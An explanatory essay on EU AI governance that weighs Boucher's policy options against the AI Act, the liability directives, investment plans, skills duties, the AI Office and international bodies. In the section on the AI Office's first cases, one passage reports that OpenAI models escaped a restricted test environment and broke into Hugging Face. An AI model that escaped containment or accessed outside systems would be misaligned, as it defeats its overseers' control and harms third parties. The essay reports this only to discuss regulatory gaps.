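A year later, the European Commission's proposed AI Act relied much more on providers to assess their own systems. AI in products such as medical devices would still need outside checks, but providers would do their own assessments in seven of the eight listed areas, including recruitment and policing. According to the explanatory memorandum, systems in the eighth area, biometric identification, would need an outside assessment. But Article 43 of the proposal let providers assess these systems themselves if they had fully applied harmonised standards or common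 specifications.

The main criticism of self-assessment is that a company has an interest in passing its own product. The EU's data protection authorities argued in a joint opinion of June 2021 that an outside body should generally assess high-risk AI before it goes on sale.

The European Commission had already replied in the memorandum that the law was new, the sector was changing quickly, and few people yet had the expertise to audit AI. Providers would still have to document their compliance, and authorities could inspect them afterwards. More than half of the respondents to its consultation who expressed a view preferred this combination of self-checks and later inspection. That is weak evidence that it would work, because the support came especially from business associations, whose members would be checking their own compliance.

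The shortage of auditors was a good reason to start with self-assessment, but not to keep it permanently. The Commission seems to have accepted this, because it reserved the power to extend outside assessment to the other seven areas without a new law.

The later inspections in the 2021 proposal come closest to Boucher's audits. Authorities would have full access to the data used to train and test a system, and could demand its source code if they needed it to judge compliance. Fines for using banned AI or breaking the rules on data would be up to €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. For most other breaches, the limit would be €20 million or 4%.

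The Parliament and the Council kept this structure but made source code harder to obtain by requiring authorities to first try to assess the system from its data and documents. They raised the maximum fine for banned practices to €35 million or 7% of turnover, and lowered it for most other breaches to €15 million or 3%.

### Public records and whistleblowers

A public register could show which AI systems operate in high-risk areas and who is responsible for them. The 2021 proposal would have required providers to enter systems from the eight listed areas in an EU database open to everyone. The adopted law also requires public bodies to register their use of such systems. But it puts systems for policing, migration and border control in a section that the public cannot see, although these are among the uses people have most reason to want information about.

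Boucher also suggests public collections of personalised prices, news, advertisements and political messages, with details of how the recipients were chosen. The EU has partly adopted this idea in its Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to keep public archives of their advertisements, including how each one was targeted. There is no similar archive of personalised prices.

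Employees may know about illegal uses of data or algorithms long before an inspector does. Boucher therefore proposes stronger protection for whistleblowers and new ways to report anonymously. The Commission's White Paper and its 2021 proposal for the AI Act did not specifically address whistleblowing. The Parliament and the Council extended the EU's general whistleblower law, which forbids retaliation, to people who report breaches of the AI Act. The Commission opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025.

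### Who pays for damage

Safety rules are meant to prevent harm, and liability rules decide who pays when they fail. The opacity of many AI systems makes it hard for victims to prove what went wrong. Boucher draws mainly on a 2019 report by another of the Commission's expert groups, on liability and new technologies. The group thought existing rules broadly adequate but set out these options:

- Identify the operator by asking who really controls the system. This may be a company providing a service remotely, and not the person using the product.
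- Make operators of high-risk AI strictly liable, so that they pay for damage even if nobody proves fault. Operators of other AI would answer only for choosing, running, monitoring and maintaining it properly.
- Hold manufacturers responsible for defects that arise after sale, if the changes that caused them were within the manufacturer's control.
- Require insurance for high-risk AI, as for cars, and set up a fund for victims who cannot find out who or what harmed them.
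- Require developers to keep secure logs of what a system did. A producer that failed to provide for them could be automatically liable.
- Place liability on existing people and organisations, and not on the AI itself.

### A delivery robot

Suppose a shop uses a delivery robot on public pavements. The manufacturer sends a remote update that makes the robot brake too late, and the next day the robot breaks a pedestrian's leg.

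Under the law in 2020, the pedestrian injured by the shop's robot might have struggled to obtain compensation. The manufacturer was liable for defective products without proof of fault, but she had to prove the defect and its link to her injury. The manufacturer could reply that the robot had no defect when it was sold. She could also sue the shop, but most national laws would require her to prove that the shop was at fault, and it had only let the robot update itself.

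The expert group's options would help her. If the manufacturer ran the robot's software and chose its routes, it might count as the operator instead of the shop. If the law classed pavement robots as high-risk, the operator would have to pay even if it had been careful. The rule on later defects would make the manufacturer responsible for its update. The logs could show when the robot detected her and when it braked. Insurance would ensure there was money to pay her.

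### One directive withdrawn, another about to apply

The European Commission's 2021 proposal set out requirements for AI before and after sale. The Commission left the question of who should compensate the pedestrian to separate initiatives. In October 2020, the Parliament had already called for strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI.

The Commission responded in September 2022 with two draft directives. One of them, the AI Liability Directive, covered claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. It did not include strict liability for operators. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the draft because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

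The other draft became the new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853. It covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and makes these changes:

- Software, including AI, counts as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.
- A manufacturer remains liable for defects caused by its own updates, or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety.
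- Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and presume that the product was defective if it refuses.
- Courts can also presume a defect, or its link to the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that it is likely.
- Compensation covers medically recognised psychological harm and the loss of personal, non-professional data, as well as injury and damage to property.

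If the robot went on sale in 2027, the pedestrian would have a strong claim against the manufacturer, which could no longer argue that the defect arose after sale. Her claim against the shop would hardly change, because national law still determines when a business that merely uses a product has to pay.

The directive helps much less when AI causes no injury or damage to property. A job applicant unlawfully rejected by recruitment software cannot use the directive to claim for discrimination or lost wages. The AI Liability Directive might have helped with such a claim, but without it the applicant has to rely on existing discrimination, data protection and national liability law.

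## Public investment, skills, oversight bodies and international coordination

Besides bans, standards and liability rules, which act on companies, Boucher lists ways to build a society's capacity to develop, use and govern AI. These are public funding, training, expert public bodies and agreements with other countries. Most depend more on budgets and staff than on a law on AI.

### Money, infrastructure and small firms

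Europe has a more fragmented market than the United States and less venture capital, and both make it harder for small firms to grow. Boucher lists these responses:

- Capital. The EU could strengthen bodies such as the European Innovation Council, which funds risky projects with high potential returns.
- Infrastructure. AI needs good data, which depends on fast networks, connected devices, cloud services and powerful computers.
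- A single digital market. Selling a digital service in another member state should be as easy as selling it at home. In healthcare, this may require common standards for storing and transferring patients' data.
- Support for small firms. Many don't know what AI could do for them. Digital innovation hubs already give technical advice, and governments could add site visits and business mentoring.
- A path to maturity. Many successful European AI firms hope that a larger company will buy them, as Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Support at every stage of growth could give them an alternative.
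- Public procurement. Authorities could help start-ups mature by buying products with social value from them.

How firms mature affects the value of the other measures. If foreign companies buy the best European firms, European taxpayers may pay for the early research while most of the later profits go abroad.

### Mission-oriented innovation

In mission-oriented innovation, a government chooses a concrete social goal and directs public funding towards it. One model is the Apollo programme. Boucher writes that a mission should be bold, measurable and realistic, involve several disciplines and industries, and allow different bottom-up solutions. Governments can support missions with prizes, grants and procurement.

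Boucher gives self-driving cars as an example of a missed opportunity. They could free people from driving while leaving just as many private cars on the road. A mission to reduce pollution and congestion might instead produce shared vehicles that take people from door to door.

Boucher also cites the Human Brain Project, a less encouraging example. The EU chose it as a flagship research project in 2013, after its founder had spoken of simulating a human brain within ten years. That goal was bold and easy to explain, but unrealistic. The project ended in 2023 without such a simulation, although it produced useful research tools.

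### A means to an end, or more AI

Missions fit Boucher's view that AI "is not an end in itself". The European Commission's White Paper put more weight on how many organisations use AI. The Commission called it essential that public administrations, hospitals and transport services "rapidly begin to deploy" AI, and planned an "Adopt AI programme" to help them buy it.

Suppose a hospital has long waiting lists. A programme that measures uptake succeeds when the hospital buys AI scheduling software, whereas one that starts from the problem succeeds when patients wait less, even if the best solution is to hire more nurses.

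The two documents differ more in emphasis than in principle. Boucher also wants more small firms to use AI, and the Commission hoped that AI would help fight disease and climate change. There is also a practical case for encouraging uptake, because organisations often learn what a tool is good for only by trying it.

Uptake risks becoming the goal because it is easy to count. The EU wants 75% of firms to use AI by 2030, according to the European Court of Auditors. Reaching that figure would not show that the firms or their customers were better off. In its Apply AI Strategy of October 2025, the Commission went further and encouraged an "AI first" policy, under which organisations consider AI whenever they make strategic decisions.

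### Investment targets and results

The White Paper put 2016 investment in AI at €3.2 billion in Europe, €6.5 billion in Asia and €12.1 billion in North America. The European Commission wanted to attract more than €20 billion a year in the EU over the following decade, over six times Europe's 2016 figure. This target included private money and national budgets, and the EU itself planned to contribute about €1 billion a year.

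The White Paper also mentioned a proposal to spend more than €4 billion on computing, data and cloud infrastructure. It mentioned a €100 million pilot fund to invest in AI and blockchain firms as well. Every member state would have at least one innovation hub specialising in AI.

The European Court of Auditors published a critical report on the results in May 2024:

- The EU had an earlier target of €20 billion in total for 2018 to 2020, and met it, according to Belga News Agency's *EU lags behind leading nations in AI investments*. But the auditors cited estimates that the gap with the United States more than doubled over the same period, to over €10 billion.
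- The Commission had not updated its investment targets since 2018, and it was unclear how much each member state would contribute.
- EU spending on AI research had generally increased, but had not attracted much more private money.
- Testing facilities and shared data spaces were slow to start, and innovators received only modest capital from the EU.
- The EU spent €600 million less on AI than planned because its research programme, Horizon Europe, started late, according to Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024).

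The auditors also found that the Commission did not monitor investment systematically, so it is hard to tell how close the EU has come to €20 billion a year since 2020.

In February 2025, the Commission announced InvestAI, which aims to mobilise €200 billion, ten times the old annual target. This includes €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training advanced models. By October 2025, the EU had chosen 19 sites for smaller "AI factories", which give start-ups and researchers access to supercomputers. The Apply AI Strategy added about €1 billion to promote the use of AI in industry and public services.

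The AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 covers InvestAI and the gigafactories, along with data, skills and adoption. The European Commission presented the plan's first-year results to member states in March 2026, according to its *Seventh AI Board meeting* (2026). The €200 billion is an aim, and the Commission expects most of it to come from private investors. The auditors had found that attracting private money was one of the weaknesses of its earlier programmes.

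### Training people

Boucher's options for skills cover most of a working life:

- Schools could teach programming earlier and combine it with other subjects, including the humanities. Universities could teach future doctors and lawyers about the AI they will use.
- Pupils could spend more time on skills that transfer between jobs, such as solving problems and learning how to learn.
- Workers could retrain in mid-career, before they lose their jobs. Most existing training consists of very short courses from employers or longer programmes for unemployed people. Universities and professional institutes could support longer training at work.
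- Governments could help new occupations become established. Boucher imagines a digital adviser who helps people manage their privacy settings and hold companies to account. Such advisers would need recognised qualifications, and public services could employ some of them.
- Universities struggle to match the salaries and projects that companies offer. They could let researchers keep an academic post while working in industry, and governments could make visas easier for researchers from abroad.

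The advice on transferable skills has stayed more relevant than the advice on programming, because AI models can now write much of the code beginners used to learn to write. Pupils may still benefit from learning how programs work, but fewer will need to write programs themselves.

The White Paper was most specific about advanced skills. The European Commission planned networks of leading universities that would attract top professors and offer master's programmes in AI, along with a "lighthouse" research centre to attract talent from around the world. The Commission also wanted more women to train and work in the field, and suggested helping regulators improve their AI skills. For mid-career workers, the White Paper mostly referred to future plans.

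In the revised Coordinated Plan, published with the 2021 proposal, the Commission offered EU funding for specialised courses, traineeships and doctoral students, and promised ethical guidelines for teachers who use AI. It could not require schools to teach programming, because the EU treaties leave the content of teaching to member states. This limits how far the EU can carry out Boucher's options for schools.

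Since February 2025, the AI Act has required companies and public bodies that provide or use AI to take measures to give their staff sufficient "AI literacy", meaning the knowledge to use the systems in an informed way and recognise their risks. Neither the White Paper nor the 2021 proposal had included this duty. The level required depends on the person's experience and the system's purpose. A recruiter who screens applicants with AI, for example, would need to know that it can be biased. The act sets no specific fine for neglecting this training and leaves penalties to national law.

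In November 2025, the Commission proposed removing the AI literacy duty on organisations and instead requiring itself and the member states to encourage training. This would reduce the burden on small firms, but the organisations least interested in training could ignore it. A year later, member states compared their experience of implementing AI literacy at a meeting described by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

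### The case for an AI agency

The European Parliament called for a new EU agency in a 2017 resolution on robotics and again in a 2019 resolution on industrial policy. The Commission replied that existing instruments and resources were enough. Boucher takes neither side, but argues that if the EU adopts audits of algorithms, a system for reporting problems and public records of AI, or needs experts to decide which uses are high-risk, an agency to do this work becomes more attractive.

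The argument for a general AI agency depends on auditors being scarce. Without the agency, authorities for data protection, consumer rights and product safety would compete to hire them. But a medicines regulator understands hospitals better than a general AI agency would, and the White Paper stressed that new structures should not duplicate existing ones in fields such as finance, aviation and medicines. Boucher partly accepts this objection, since an agency would still have to work closely with other authorities and could not replace their specialist knowledge.

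A smaller option is an AI ombudsperson with the power to audit and investigate both companies and public bodies. A central service could also record complaints about deepfakes or unfair decisions, so that repeated problems with the same product are less likely to be mistaken for isolated ones.

In its White Paper, the European Commission preferred a network of national authorities supported by a committee of experts. In 2021, it proposed a European Artificial Intelligence Board made up of national supervisors and the European Data Protection Supervisor, with the Commission in the chair. The board could give advice and issue opinions, but it could not investigate or fine companies. National authorities would do that, and the Commission estimated they would need between 1 and 25 full-time staff in each member state.

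### Who enforces the AI Act

The Commission moved towards a central body after all when it set up the AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, according to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026). The office is part of the Commission, not an independent agency. It shares enforcement with other authorities, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains.

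| Body | Who belongs to it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Commission staff | Enforces the rules for general-purpose models, for systems from the same provider as the underlying model, and for AI in very large online platforms and search engines |
| National authorities | Bodies that each member state designates | Enforce the rules for most other AI systems |
| European Data Protection Supervisor | The EU's own data protection authority | Enforces the rules for AI that EU institutions use |
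| AI Board | Representatives of the member states | Coordinates and advises |
| Scientific Panel | 60 independent experts | Advises on general-purpose models and can warn of systemic risks |
| Advisory Forum | 174 members from companies, universities and civil society | Advises the Commission and the board |

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the office's powers over general-purpose models, in force since August, as a series of steps:

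1. It can demand documents and information from a provider.
2. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary.
3. It can require the provider to comply or reduce a serious risk. In an extreme case, it can restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the market.

The Commission can also fine a provider, up to the act's usual limit of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

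Boucher was partly right about when a central body would become attractive. The EU adopted inspections, public records and a high-risk class, but left most of that work to national authorities. It centralised the supervision of general-purpose models, for which the 2021 proposal had no separate rules. Companies sell the same model in every member state, so it would make little sense for 27 authorities to each evaluate it. Christoph adds that central supervision avoids the uneven national enforcement that has slowed the GDPR.

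The AI Office must also promote AI. Its units cover research and innovation as well as safety and compliance, so the same organisation encourages European companies to build models and may later have to fine them. An independent agency would reduce this conflict of interest.

The office has an online tool, similar to the complaints service Boucher proposed, through which anyone can report a suspected breach. But it covers only the systems that the office supervises, so complaints about most recruitment software would have to go to a national authority.

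### Staff and first cases

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in 2026, including over 40 working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the evaluation unit had 36 people in July. The campaign group Pour Demain, in a report that Christoph cites, recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

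National authorities were also behind schedule. Each member state had to name a single contact point by August 2025, but only eight had notified the Commission by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The authorities still have time to hire staff before high-risk duties start in December 2027, but they will be competing with companies for the same experts.

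Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers. By November, the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response.

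One of these incidents exposed a gap in the law as well as a shortage of staff. In July, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear whether the office could act, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Hiring more inspectors would not help if the law did not let them inspect unreleased models.

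### Ways to influence other countries

Boucher describes several forms of international coordination, which need different amounts of agreement:

- Leading by example needs none. When the GDPR took effect, global platforms introduced features that complied with it for users everywhere, and not only in the EU.
- Trade conditions use the EU's bargaining power. The EU could require minimum standards for AI before it signs a trade deal or shares technology. Boucher warns that conditions which are too burdensome may push development underground.
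- Joint research and dialogue prepare for problems that may never arise, such as artificial consciousness or AI that improves itself. If the main governments and companies already know each other, they can respond together more quickly.
- A scientific panel, an "IPCC for AI", could give governments a shared account of the evidence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses research on the climate without prescribing policies.

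For international coordination, the White Paper relied mainly on the EU's example and its trade policy. The European Commission said it would "strive to export its values across the world" and use trade talks to challenge undue limits on data flows. It also supported work at the OECD, whose principles for AI the G20 had endorsed in 2019. The White Paper did not propose a scientific panel or a dialogue on self-improving AI.

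The EU leads by example most effectively when companies find it cheaper to make one version of a product than two. A provider that has to document a model for the EU can reuse most of that work elsewhere, but it can easily show deepfake labels to European users only. Other governments also have to want to follow, and by September 2026 delays had turned the AI Act from a blueprint into a "cautionary tale", as Uuk put it in summarising the *New York Times* report.

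### Treaties, panels and dialogues

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, opened a Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed it on the first day. Countries that ratify it must ensure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, they can either apply the convention's duties directly or address the risks in another way. National security is largely exempt.

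The United Nations now has a scientific panel of the kind Boucher described. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, although the United States voted against the appointments. The panel's annual reports summarise evidence without prescribing policy, and do not cover military AI. Annual reports suit AI better than the IPCC's full assessments, which take several years, but even a year is long when new models appear every few months.

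The closest match to the dialogue Boucher suggested is between the United States and China, and it does not include the EU. In September 2026, the US announced regular talks on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). Many of the leading AI developers are in these two countries, so an incident channel between them could be useful even without a wider treaty.

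The EU belongs to an international network for evaluating advanced AI, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. It has backed a proposal from Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has promised to keep seeking an agreement despite US resistance.

### Whether AI is a race

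Boucher objects to the metaphor of an AI "race" because it can lead governments that believe they are behind to copy the leaders, even if the leaders have different aims and values. If each country drops safeguards to keep up, the result is a race to the bottom. The metaphor also hides the benefits of cooperation, since researchers in one country can use a discovery made in another.

The Commission had written in its White Paper of a "race for global leadership" in industry, health and transport. In 2024 Mihails Kozlovs, who led the Court of Auditors' investigation, went further and warned of a risk that "the winner takes it all".

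Competition matters because training advanced models requires a large investment before any income arrives, and a company with many customers can use its revenue to build the next model. A region without its own developers depends on foreign companies, which may raise their prices or withdraw their products. Boucher recognises a similar danger with 5G networks, where buying from foreign suppliers may be fastest and cheapest but can create security weaknesses.

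This is an argument for having capable European suppliers, which is a more modest goal than leading the world in AI. A hospital, for example, needs a reliable system that it can keep using, but not necessarily one from the company with the most advanced model.

Officials in Brussels have warned that competition is leading companies to release powerful models without enough testing, according to a *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarises. As with voluntary ethics codes, a shared requirement would protect careful developers better than relying on each company to restrain itself.
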